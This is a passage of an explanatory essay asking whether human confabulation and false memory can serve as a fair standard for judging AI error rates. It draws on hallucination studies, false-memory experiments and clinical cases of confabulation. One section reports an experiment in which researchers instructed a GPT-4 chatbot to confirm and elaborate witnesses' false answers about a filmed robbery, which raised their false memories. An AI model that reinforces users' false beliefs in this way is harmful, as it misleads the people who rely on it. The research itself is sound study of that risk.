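# Human confabulation and false memory as a reference standard for AI reliability

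## The claim that AI errs less than people, and what a fair comparison needs

People misremember events, invent reasons for their own choices and overrate their own judgement. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, also produce false statements, often in a confident tone. Because both make errors, human error has become a common standard for judging AI. The argument is that if society tolerates a certain rate of human error, a machine that errs no more often is reliable enough. Whether that follows depends partly on evidence from psychology, medicine, law and engineering, and partly on exactly what is being compared.

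Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a widely repeated version of the comparison. Dataconomy's *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (2025) reports that he made it at a press briefing in San Francisco on 22 May 2025, when a reporter asked about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. According to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), Amodei answered that it depends how you measure it, but that he suspected models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways".

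The evidence behind the remark was thin. According to Madhyamam's *AI hallucinates less than humans*, Amodei pointed out that people in politics, the media and other professions make mistakes too, which is true but gives no rate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a similar argument from human memory. Business Today reported firmer evidence from internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat human participants on factual quizzes. It said Amodei cited these tests at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, but the article appeared on 26 May and the organisers had scheduled the fair for 11 to 14 June (VivaTech, 2025). The quizzes may well exist, but Business Today didn't give the scores, the questions or a description of the participants, so nobody can check the claim against them. A more general difficulty, noted in Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less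 than humans*, is that most hallucination tests compare models with each other and leave people out.

In July 2026 Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the future of technology, discussed errors in AI search with the economist Robin Hanson and asked whether the studies compared them with human error on the same task. One large study did not test people. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported that the tools answered more than 60 percent of 1,600 queries incorrectly, from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. The researchers had picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the source within the first three results, so a person with a search engine would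 probably do well.

Other critics reject the comparison outright. The digital ethics writer Per Axbom called it bizarre in September 2025: "I use a calculator when I want the right answer, ALL THE TIME." A faulty calculator is not acceptable just because people are bad at long division. The analogy is strong when a task has one right answer that dependable software already finds, but weaker for summarising a long report, where neither people nor existing tools come close to zero errors. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a person would otherwise do the task, as Sandberg's question assumes, or a reliable machine would, as Axbom's objection assumes.

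Amodei also said that AI models err in "more surprising ways". Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe some differences in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Human mistakes, they wrote, cluster at the edges of what a person knows, so someone who fails one calculus problem will probably fail the next. They also increase with fatigue and often come with an admission of ignorance. Language models, by their account, err more evenly across subjects and sound just as sure when they are wrong. Institutions have built their checks around human failings, for example by rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments. A machine with a lower error rate could still do more damage if its errors get past such checks.

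Schneier and Sanders were describing the models of early 2025, and they conceded that people show some of the same oddities. Survey respondents, for example, also change their answers when the wording of a question changes. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but that their remaining errors sounded plausible and so were harder for readers to notice than absurd ones.

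### Hallucination, confabulation and false memory

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) objected to using the word for AI because language models have no sensory experiences and no evidence shows that they are conscious. They preferred "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false details without recognising them as false. Patients with dementia, brain injuries or Korsakoff's syndrome (a severe memory disorder) confabulate. Smith and colleagues admitted that the word is less well known and less evocative. In a 2023 UNLV post, *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, a psychologist made the same case and added that the loose use of "hallucination" stigmatises people who do hallucinate.

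de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also favour "confabulation" for text, though they think "hallucination" fits speech-recognition software better, because that software starts from sound and sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. They limit the likeness to behaviour. Patients and models both fill gaps with something coherent, but a patient's confabulation comes from a breakdown in a conscious system that remembers and monitors itself, and a model's comes from predicting the next piece of text. They also leave out the model that repeats an error in its training data. Such a model is misinformed, in their terms, and is not confabulating.

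A third camp dislikes both words. *Worth Reading* (2026) reports that the blogger Scott Alexander calls AI errors "shameless guesses", because training rewards a correct answer and does not penalise a wrong one.

Technical papers define "confabulation" in narrower, conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) uses it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for nearly the opposite, errors that persist however the model is run. *ReFACT* (2025) uses it for fluent, plausible text with subtle factual errors. A "confabulation rate" from one of these papers therefore can't be compared with a rate from another, let alone with one from a memory clinic.

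In the broad sense, a confabulation is a false statement or explanation that a person or model produces without intending to deceive or being aware that it is false. Only this sense fits patients, healthy people and models. In AI, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A false memory is a sincere memory of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. A person can have a false memory without ever mentioning it, and can confabulate a reason for a choice without misremembering any event.

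### Ground truth, human baseline and acceptance threshold

Calling human fallibility a "reference standard" for AI is ambiguous because the phrase can mean three things. It can mean the ground truth, the record or method that decides which answers count as correct. Doctors usually use the phrase this way, as when they check the reading of a scan against a biopsy. It can also mean the human baseline, which is the measured error rate of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. Or it can mean the acceptance threshold, the level of performance a system must reach before someone allows its use.

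People can dispute which answer is correct even for simple facts. In 2026 an outside analysis scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with an answer key from OpenAI. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that the key contained wrong answers, that one AI had graded another and that the questions did not resemble real searches. Google has an obvious interest in making these objections, but anyone can check the first by going through the key. Where the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error, whether a person or an AI gives it.

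Human baselines are often vague. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that developers may describe a model as "above human average" without defining the humans. They ask developers to report who the people were, how they were recruited, what they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and how the testers drew out their performance. The last item matters because people with little time or little reason to try will score below their ability, which makes the model look better.

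Even a perfect human baseline would not settle what error rate to accept from AI. Suppose that clerks who type addresses into a database get 4 percent of them wrong. A charity that posts a newsletter might accept software with a 6 percent error rate, because the software is nearly free and a lost newsletter does little harm. A court that sends out summonses might insist on 1 percent and pay for a second check. The baseline is the same, but the two differ in how much harm an error does, how much speed matters and how likely somebody is to catch the mistake. Users demand far better than human performance from calculators. By contrast, Schneier on Security's *Where AI Provides Value* (2025) argues that an AI system can be worth using when it is "merely good and fast, or adequate and scalable".

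### The choices behind a comparison

A fair comparison has to define what counts as an error, and the hardest cases are abstentions, where a person or model declines to answer when unsure. *FactNet* (2026) classifies answers as correct, hallucinated or refused, and calculates the hallucination rate only over the questions the model did not refuse. A model that refuses 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong has a rate of 20 percent by this method and 10 percent over all questions. In the Tow Center's tests, the paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered more queries correctly than the free versions but also had higher error rates, because they tended to give a definite wrong answer when they could have declined.

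The error count also depends on how confidence is treated. Business Today quoted Amodei as defining a hallucination as "confidently saying something that's wrong". ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the Tow Center's 200 excerpts and signalled doubt in only 15 of its responses, so at least 119 errors would still count under that definition. A person who hedged more would score better without knowing more, so calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, needs to be measured separately. When the task is to detect something, such as a tumour or a forged signature, a single error rate mixes missed cases with false alarms. Researchers therefore report sensitivity (the share of true cases a test detects) and specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly clears).

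An error rate also needs an exposure, the amount of activity over which one counts errors, such as miles driven or questions answered. A count of false statements means little unless one knows how much text they came from.

Studies that compare AI with people use different human baselines. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares the same AI scores with two human averages from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. One average covers all contestants, and the other covers only gold medallists, roughly the top twelfth. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline, which is therefore higher than the experts' average. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the five fastest solvers of each puzzle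 on a mathematics website, and acknowledges that this sample represents only the fast end of the range.

The time and aids allowed vary just as much. The olympiad contestants had five hours for three tasks, while the AI had one response per run. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same time and computing budgets as the models, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which AI systems build other AI agents, set its two human participants per task a soft limit of four hours and let them use an AI coding assistant. The AI system trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks, but it was being compared with a person and an AI together. Nobody knows which of the fastest Project Euler solvers had such help. Comparing AI with unaided people shows what it could replace, but letting people use AI is closer to how many of them now work.

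Finally, a fair comparison needs to account for the severity of errors, which often decides the ranking. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), which grades answers to programmers' questions, deducts more for invented information than for omissions. OpenAI's o3 was still among the best performers, although 10 of its 15 answers contained hallucinations. Several models that hallucinated less scored lower because they left more out. A heavier penalty for invention could have reversed that order. Severity also depends on whether errors repeat. A hundred copies of one model may all fail on the same case, whereas a hundred clerks tend to make different mistakes. Errors are correlated when many copies or users of a system make them on the same cases because of a shared cause, and they can do harm that doesn't show up in an average error rate.

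### One set of errors, two verdicts

Measuring exposure in documents instead of statements can reverse a comparison, as this invented example shows. A group of people and an AI system each write 100 documents, each containing 20 factual statements. The people make 60 errors, all in 12 documents written when they were tired or knew too little about the subject. The AI makes 40 errors, one in each of 40 documents.

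| | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| False statements | 60 | 40 |
| Errors per statement | 3% | 2% |
| Documents with at least one error | 12 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The AI's error rate is a third lower than the human rate per statement but more than three times as high per document, because human errors are concentrated in a few documents. If each human statement had an independent 3 percent chance of being false, about 46 percent of human documents would contain at least one error (1 − 0.97²⁰). The actual share is 12 percent. A reader looking up a single fact should care about the rate per statement, while a lawyer who needs a contract with no errors should care about the rate per document.

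Weighting errors by severity can reverse the result again. Suppose 10 of the AI's errors are serious, compared with 3 of the people's, and a serious error counts *w* times as much as a minor one. The AI's weighted total is then 30 + 10*w* and the people's is 57 + 3*w*, so the AI does better only if *w* is below about 3.9.

Real tools can also have the same share of faulty responses but different numbers of errors. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools on questions about a set of documents and found hallucinations in 4 of Gemini's 10 responses and 6 of ChatGPT's 15, which is 40 percent for both. But Gemini's faulty responses averaged 4 hallucinations each, and ChatGPT's averaged 1.5. Across all responses, the averages were 1.6 for Gemini and 0.6 for ChatGPT. The samples are tiny, so the ratio between the tools might differ in a larger test.

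Once the errors are counted, someone still has to decide what result is good enough, and there are three candidate rules. The parity standard accepts an AI system if it errs no more than the human baseline. In the invented example, the AI meets this standard when errors are counted per statement but not when they are counted per document. The better-than-human standard requires the AI to beat the baseline by some margin. If it had to err at most half as often as people, it would fail by both measures. A fixed standard sets the threshold without reference to human performance. If the threshold were one false statement in a thousand, both the AI and the people would fail.

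## Laboratory experiments that produce false memories

People remember an event by rebuilding it from the traces that remain and filling the gaps with general knowledge, expectations and things they have heard since. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described memory this way in 1932. Part of the rebuilding is working out where each fragment came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. Someone who pictures a blue car, for example, has to judge whether they saw it, heard about it or imagined it. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), a review of this research for expert witnesses, adds that each act of recall can change a memory, so that the next recall starts from an altered version.

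Psychologists can deliberately produce false memories in healthy people, and their experiments are the source of many of the figures people quote to show how unreliable human memory is. Whether any of those figures can serve as a human baseline depends on how the experimenters got them.

### Word lists

The simplest procedure takes a few minutes. An experimenter reads out fifteen words: bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy. The listeners then write down all the words they can remember. Many of them write "sleep", which was not on the list.

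In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure, people hear lists of words, each made up of close associates of one missing word. James Deese devised the method in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995 with 24 lists. The usual explanation is that the associates bring the missing word to mind, and the listener mistakes having thought of it for having heard it. According to *Tricks of Memory*, by Roediger and McDermott, people recall and recognise the missing word about as often as the words they heard, and the illusion persists even when they try to avoid it. They regard such errors as natural for an intelligent mind, because a mind that draws inferences will sometimes remember an inference as a fact.

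How often people falsely remember the missing word depends heavily on the list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists, all written to produce this error. The lists for "sleep" and "window" each led at least 60 percent of participants to recall the missing word, but the list for "king" led only 10 percent to do so. When participants only had to say whether they recognised the missing word, the rates were above 80 percent for "sleep" and "window" and 27 percent for "king".

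### Misleading questions

Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist most closely associated with false memory, began by studying how the wording of questions affects memory. In 1974 she and John Palmer showed 150 people a film of a car crash. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked another 50 the same question with "hit" instead. They didn't ask the remaining 50 about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. According to Themantic Education's *Key Study*, 16 people in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group with no speed question.

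In the last group, which provides the baseline, about one person in eight reported broken glass without hearing a loaded verb, perhaps because crashes usually produce it. The rate was almost the same with "hit" but 20 percentage points higher with "smashed." The experiment is therefore good evidence of the effect of one word, but much weaker evidence of how often people misremember crashes.

Later experimenters replaced the loaded verb with plainly false information. *The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995) describes the standard design. Participants watch an event, half of them then receive a misleading account of it, and all of them try to recall the original. In one experiment, people saw a killing in a town square and then read a description that called a blue vehicle white. They tended to say later that they had seen a white one. Psychologists call this the misinformation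 effect. Misled participants have also "remembered" a moustache on a clean-shaven man and a barn in a landscape with no buildings. In some experiments, they were 30 or 40 percent less accurate than people who got no false information.

### Implanted childhood events

Those participants had witnessed an event, but Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell wanted to know whether suggestion could create a memory of an entire event that had not happened. They recruited 24 people, each with an older relative who supplied three true stories from the participant's early childhood. The relative also described a typical family shopping trip and confirmed that the participant had not been lost in a mall at around the age of five. The researchers used these details to write a fourth story, in which the child got lost, cried, got help from an elderly woman and rejoined the family.

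Participants received all four stories in a booklet, believing each came from their relative. They wrote down what they remembered of each, or that they remembered nothing, and then gave two interviews, one to two weeks apart. In the booklets, 7 of the 24 claimed some memory of being lost. One later changed her mind, leaving 6 (25 percent) who claimed a memory in both interviews. The participants remembered something about 68 percent of the true events. Loftus and Pickrell called their result an "existence proof" and made no claim about how many people could be misled this way.

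Other researchers implanted memories of stranger events. Drouin and colleagues recount that Ira Hyman's team told 51 students about invented childhood mishaps, such as spilling punch on a bride's parents. Nobody recalled the invented event in the first interview, but about a quarter did by the third. Kimberley Wade's team showed 20 students doctored photographs of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. After three interviews, the researchers judged that half of the students had at least a partial memory of the ride.

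In 2017 Alan Scoboria and colleagues pooled 423 reports from eight such experiments and scored them all by one scheme. They classified about 30 percent as false memories and a further 23 percent as accepting the event to some degree without remembering it. *False memories in forensic psychology* (2024) divides the false memories into full or "robust" ones, which made up 22 percent of all reports, and partial ones, which made up 8.5 percent. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rate reached 46 percent when experimenters used personal details, asked people to imagine the event and showed no photograph.

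*Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest repeat of the original experiment, an Irish study that followed the 1995 method with 123 participants and an analysis registered in advance. The share of participants with a false memory rose from 15 percent in the booklet to 19 percent in the first interview and 35 percent in the second. The interviewers encouraged people to imagine and speculate, which may explain the rise. Reports of the true events also rose, from 75 to 87 percent, and it is hard to say how much of that increase came from real recovery and how much from the same prompting.

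### What counts as a memory

Researchers read the transcripts and coded each one as a full memory, a partial memory or no memory. Only 8 percent of participants had a full memory and another 27 percent had a partial one, which together make up the 35 percent. One participant wrote of walking up and down the aisles, growing anxious and crying with relief at finding her mother, which was coded as a full memory. Another remembered only that the elderly lady was nice and that it was a relief to see her mother again, which counted as partial. A third could not recall the incident but imagined that she would have been upset, which counted as no memory. These categories are hard to apply. The coders' agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a third coder settled the disputed cases.

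Murphy and colleagues also asked the participants, and just 14 percent said they remembered being lost. Another 52 percent said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. People can believe an event happened without remembering it. Most people, for example, believe they were born in a certain town because someone they trust told them. A participant whose mother has apparently vouched for a story likewise has a good reason to believe it without remembering it.

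Scorers who don't separate remembering an event from accepting or imagining it can greatly overstate the rate of false memories. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70 percent of the students they told about an invented teenage crime developed rich false memories of it. Drouin and colleagues report that when Wade and colleagues rescored the data with schemes that make this distinction, the figure fell to between 26 and 30 percent.

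Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin, persistent critics of the implantation studies, had already argued in a 2016 review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, that only about 15 percent of participants developed full false memories. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) replied in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* that the true figure was higher and that results from a few short, low-pressure interviews cannot set an upper limit. In *False Memories and Free Speech*, Brewin and Andrews pointed out that the two strictest categories in the then-unpublished pooled analysis came to about 20 percent, close to their own estimate.

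The Irish team published its transcripts, which let outsiders check an implantation study line by line for the first time. Andrews and Brewin checked them in 2024 and summarised their findings in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025). They split the story into six core details, such as being lost, crying and meeting an older woman, and looked for each one in the 43 reports the coders had classed as false memories. No one recalled all six. People with a "full" memory recalled fewer than three on average, and people with a "partial" one recalled about one. A fifth of the full group and around 60 percent of the partial group did not explicitly remember being lost.

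Andrews and Brewin also objected that some of these memories may be true. About half of the 43 participants described a real occasion of being lost, or something like it, and distinguished it from the suggested one. One said, "My memory is completely different than the other [suggested] memory." The recruitment figures make the objection plausible. Murphy and colleagues had to turn away 63 of the 186 people who started because a relative thought they might once have been lost in a shopping centre, and other relatives could have forgotten such an event. After removing the doubtful cases, Andrews and Brewin were left with five participants, or 4 percent of the sample.

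Wade, Loftus and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that people build false memories out of real fragments, so a real fragment in a report does not make the report true. In *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, Murphy and Greene (2025) criticized the list of six details. According to Drouin and colleagues, one of these was the child's age, which nobody with a full memory mentioned. Few people telling a childhood story would volunteer their age, so this weakens the finding that nobody recalled all six details, but it doesn't explain why so many failed to mention being lost. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) adds that both sides used shaky measurements. Agreement between Andrews and Brewin's coders fell as low as 0.49 for some details, below even the Irish team's 0.60.

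The same 123 people can therefore yield very different rates:

| How to count a false memory | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| The participant remembers the event or believes it happened | 66% |
| Coders find a full or partial memory | 35% |
| The participant picks a true story when asked which one is fake | 15% |
| The participant claims to remember the event | 14% |
| Coders find a full memory | 8% |
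| Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 4% |

For a claim about memory itself, the self-reported 14 percent is probably the fairest single figure, though some of those participants may have been recalling a real event. The 66 percent is also relevant to a comparison with AI hallucinations, because a person who believes the story without remembering it would also state a falsehood as fact. The closest machine equivalent, though, is a model that repeats an error from a document its user supplied, since both the person and the model got the falsehood from a source rather than inventing it.

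The participants were also less sure of the false event than of the true ones. Those judged by the coders to have a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 out of 10, against 6.1 for their true memories, and were much less willing to testify to it in court. Other people did not always recognize this doubt. Murphy and colleagues showed interview extracts to 1,006 mock jurors, who judged that the speaker was remembering the false event in 39 percent of cases, although only 12 percent of the speakers claimed to remember it. However, the jurors had no warning that any story might be false, and 58 percent believed the event had happened even when the speaker neither remembered nor believed it. Much of their trust must therefore have come from the interviewer's premise that the event was real.

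### Why the rates do not carry over to everyday life

All three designs show that healthy people make sincere memory errors. Because the experimenters control what each participant hears, they can also identify causes. Related ideas, loaded wording, false reports, repeated prompting and claims that seem to come from a relative can all produce false memories. Even the critics' figure of 4 percent shows that implantation can work.

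These experiments don't measure how often people misremember ordinary events, because the experimenters choose their materials to produce errors. Stadler and colleagues could have reported a false-recall rate of 10 percent or 60 percent, depending on which list they chose. An AI system that falsely recalled the missing word 30 percent of the time on every list would make fewer errors than people on the "window" list and more on the "king" list. Neither result would show how accurately people or the AI system would remember a shopping list.

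Szojka and colleagues think the laboratory figure is too high for allegations of child abuse, because few real situations combine a ready-made story, apparent confirmation from a trusted relative, repeated attempts at recall and nothing at stake. Murphy and Greene think it may be too low, because two short interviews are mild compared with months of discussion in therapy or at home. Records of real witnesses are more direct evidence on this question than another laboratory study would be.

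Adversarial AI benchmarks have the same limitation. Their makers select questions that existing models get wrong, so that the test stays difficult. Failing half of such a test does not mean that a model fails half of its users' questions, just as the "window" list does not show that people invent most of what they remember. Both kinds of test are good for finding weaknesses and checking whether a remedy works, but comparing their failure rates is misleading. Questions chosen because models get them wrong will make people look better by comparison, and lists built on human word associations may do the same for a machine that keeps an exact copy of its input. A fair baseline needs tasks sampled from the work that the person or system will do.

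### A chatbot as the interviewer

Chan, Loftus and colleagues adapted the misleading-question design to test AI's influence on memory. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute film of an armed robbery at a shop, then divided them into four groups of 50. One group had no interview. The other three answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of these groups got the questions in a written survey, another from a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third from a chatbot running on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One misleading question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

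The GPT-4 chatbot also commented on each answer. When a participant accepted a false detail, the chatbot confirmed it and elaborated. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match the records, and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo. All four groups then answered questions about the film, and most participants answered them again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants endorsed.

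| Interview | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the survey, so the harm seems to have come from the feedback rather than the chat format. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to reinforce the false answers, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can do to a witness when told to mislead, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would do so unprompted. The experiment also had no human interviewer giving the same feedback, and a person might have done as much damage. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which confirming feedback strengthened false memories, and another experiment in which a robot that gave people wrong information influenced them about as much as a person did.

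On the first day, the GPT-4 group endorsed 3.4 times as many false details as the group with no interview. A week later the ratio had fallen to 1.8, because the no-interview group's errors had nearly doubled. The questionnaire may have caused part of that increase, since it asked everyone about details like the tattoo and so suggested them to people who had never talked to the chatbot.

Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high after the GPT-4 interview as after no interview. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because part of the difference comes from how many false memories each group had. Any false memory scores at least 1 out of 3 on their confidence scale, yet the group with no interview averaged 0.475, so that average must include zeros for people who had no false memories.

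Even with these reservations, the experiment complicates the idea of a human baseline. People who had watched the same film endorsed 36 percent of the false details if a chatbot had interviewed them, compared with 11 percent if it had not. A baseline taken from people who use AI will therefore include errors that the AI caused. Under a parity standard, such a baseline could reward a bad system, because the more an assistant misleads the people in the comparison group, the easier their error rate is to match.

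## Patients who confabulate, and healthy people who invent reasons

Patients who confabulate produce false details themselves, whereas in most of the memory experiments an experimenter supplied them. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, a paper from Armin Schnider's research group, describes two such patients. One, a retired psychiatrist, was in hospital after an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) burst in her brain. She was convinced that she worked at the clinic and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her patients. The other, a young lawyer with brain inflammation, searched desperately for her files because she believed she was due in court. Both women held these beliefs even though they could see the hospital around them.

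The psychiatrist's aneurysm was on the anterior communicating artery, which joins two larger arteries at the front of the brain. Damage after a rupture there is a well-known cause of confabulation, as is Korsakoff's syndrome, which follows severe malnutrition, usually in heavy drinkers. According to *Thiamine Deficiency Induced Neurochemical, Neuroanatomical, and Neuropsychological Alterations*, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome struggle to learn anything new and can also lose memories of the 20 to 30 years before the illness.

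But severe memory loss does not always lead to confabulation. *Memory impairment caused by cerebral hematoma in the left medial temporal lobe* describes a 56-year-old insurance worker whose aneurysm burst on a different artery, towards the back of the brain. Two days after surgery, he was confused about the date and place and could not remember what he had done at New Year. But he knew he was in hospital for an illness, and he did not make anything up to fill the gap in his memory.

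Some stroke patients deny that they are paralysed, a condition called anosognosia. According to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, patients with severe cases keep denying it when an examiner demonstrates the problem, for example by asking them to clap, and may claim movements that never happened. Other patients explain away their failures. *Visuospatial Neglect* mentions patients who miss every target on the left side of a page and say they were tired or the task was boring.

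### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

A provoked confabulation is a false answer to a question. A spontaneous one comes without prompting, and the patient may act on it, as the psychiatrist did. Doctors can measure the provoked form with a standard set of questions called the Confabulation Battery. But they learn of spontaneous confabulations mainly from the patient's history, according to *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the example of a patient who claims to have spent the weekend at a friend's house when she was actually in hospital.

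Dependable rates are scarce partly because of this difference in measurement and partly because researchers disagree on how to define or classify confabulation. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* calls it a rather infrequent disorder overall, but a defining sign of Korsakoff's syndrome. Among the dementias, it is rarer in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia. *The Fornix May Play a Key Role in Korsakoff's Amnesia* reports Korsakoff-type amnesia in six of ten patients with a stroke in the subcallosal artery, a small vessel near the front of the brain, but that figure does not separate provoked from spontaneous confabulation.

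There are more estimates of how common denial of paralysis is, but they disagree. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* cites one range of 33 to 58 percent of stroke patients and another of 20 to 44 percent, depending on the time since the injury. *Visuospatial Neglect* puts unawareness of deficits at about 10 percent soon after a stroke. The condition often disappears within three months, so the rate depends heavily on when doctors test for it.

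### What has gone wrong in these patients

Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch attribute confabulation to a failure of monitoring. They argue that remembering involves searching for a memory and then checking whether the result is plausible, and that confabulating patients have a faulty memory and fail to reject its errors. Schnider places the failure earlier. He argues that a healthy brain suppresses memories irrelevant to the present before the person has time to think about them, and that this suppression fails in confabulating patients. The psychiatrist's memories of going to work were real, but she used them to decide what she should do that day.

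Gianfranco Dalla Barba argues that patients confabulate because they lose their normal awareness of time, so that a habit or a general fact about their lives feels like a particular event in their past, present or future. His group's main evidence comes from patients such as TA, whom La Corte, George and colleagues studied after an aneurysm (*Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation*, 2011). TA confabulated about personal history and plans, and about the current date and place, but not about general knowledge.

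That pattern is hard to explain with the monitoring theory, since a broken checking process should let through false general knowledge too. Moscovitch answers that questions about one's own life usually require more searching. In 1997 he and a colleague, Melo, found that confabulating patients also invented historical events when the questions required a similar search. Schnider's best evidence comes from a test in which patients pick out the pictures that repeat within a series, then do the same task with the same pictures again while ignoring the first series. Spontaneous confabulators often mistook pictures from the first series for repeats in the second, while other patients with amnesia made this mistake much less often. The test supports his theory for spontaneous confabulation, but it provides little evidence about patients who give false answers only when questioned. The theories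 may partly describe different patients.

Other accounts emphasise motive. In 1901 the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer described a "confabulation of embarrassment", which covers a gap in memory. *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* traces interest in the role of emotion back to Joseph Babinski, who named anosognosia in 1914. A wish to be well could explain why someone denies a paralysed arm, but it is a poor explanation for the lawyer's false belief, which made her frantic.

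Researchers have also linked denial of paralysis mainly to damage in the right half of the brain, which would be odd if patients denied it only to protect themselves. But damage on the left often impairs speech, so doctors may have missed denial in patients who could not describe their condition. Motive may influence what a patient confabulates, but it does not explain why the insurance worker, who had as much reason to be embarrassed, did not confabulate.

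### The checks that patients have lost

An AI system that confabulated less than a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome would have achieved very little, because nobody would let that patient give legal advice or keep medical records unsupervised. The cases are more useful for identifying what keeps most people from confabulating this way. Healthy people usually notice when a memory is out of date, and they give up a mistaken belief about where they are once they look around. The insurance worker had lost much of his memory but still knew why he was in hospital.

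Developers can test for equivalents of these checks. A language model that names a former minister as the current one makes an error like the psychiatrist's, because the statement was once true. Developers could measure how often the model makes such errors, how often it corrects them after reading a newer document, and how often it abstains when it has no information. The right comparison for each test is a healthy person given the same documents.

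### Explanations from a divided brain

Healthy people are less reliable when they explain their own behaviour. This idea draws heavily on Michael Gazzaniga's studies of split-brain patients. To treat these patients' severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the nerves connecting the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech, but after the surgery it does not receive visual information from the right half.

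*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts the best-known experiment. The researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. He then chose matching cards, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but when the experimenter asked about it, the patient said that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken coop. As *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out, he could have said "I don't know". *A little history goes a long way* describes another test, in which a patient stood up after his right hemisphere read a command to do so, and said he "needed to stretch".

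Gazzaniga attributes these answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that makes sense of whatever the person does. The experiments are persuasive because the researchers knew the real cause of each action, which they rarely can with an ordinary decision. But the experiments involved only a handful of people with unusual brains. Calculating an error rate from these anecdotes would also require knowing how often the patients admitted that they had no idea.

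### Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that healthy people do something similar. In their view, people explain a choice by inferring what would plausibly cause it, much as they would for a stranger, rather than by observing the mental process that produced it. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

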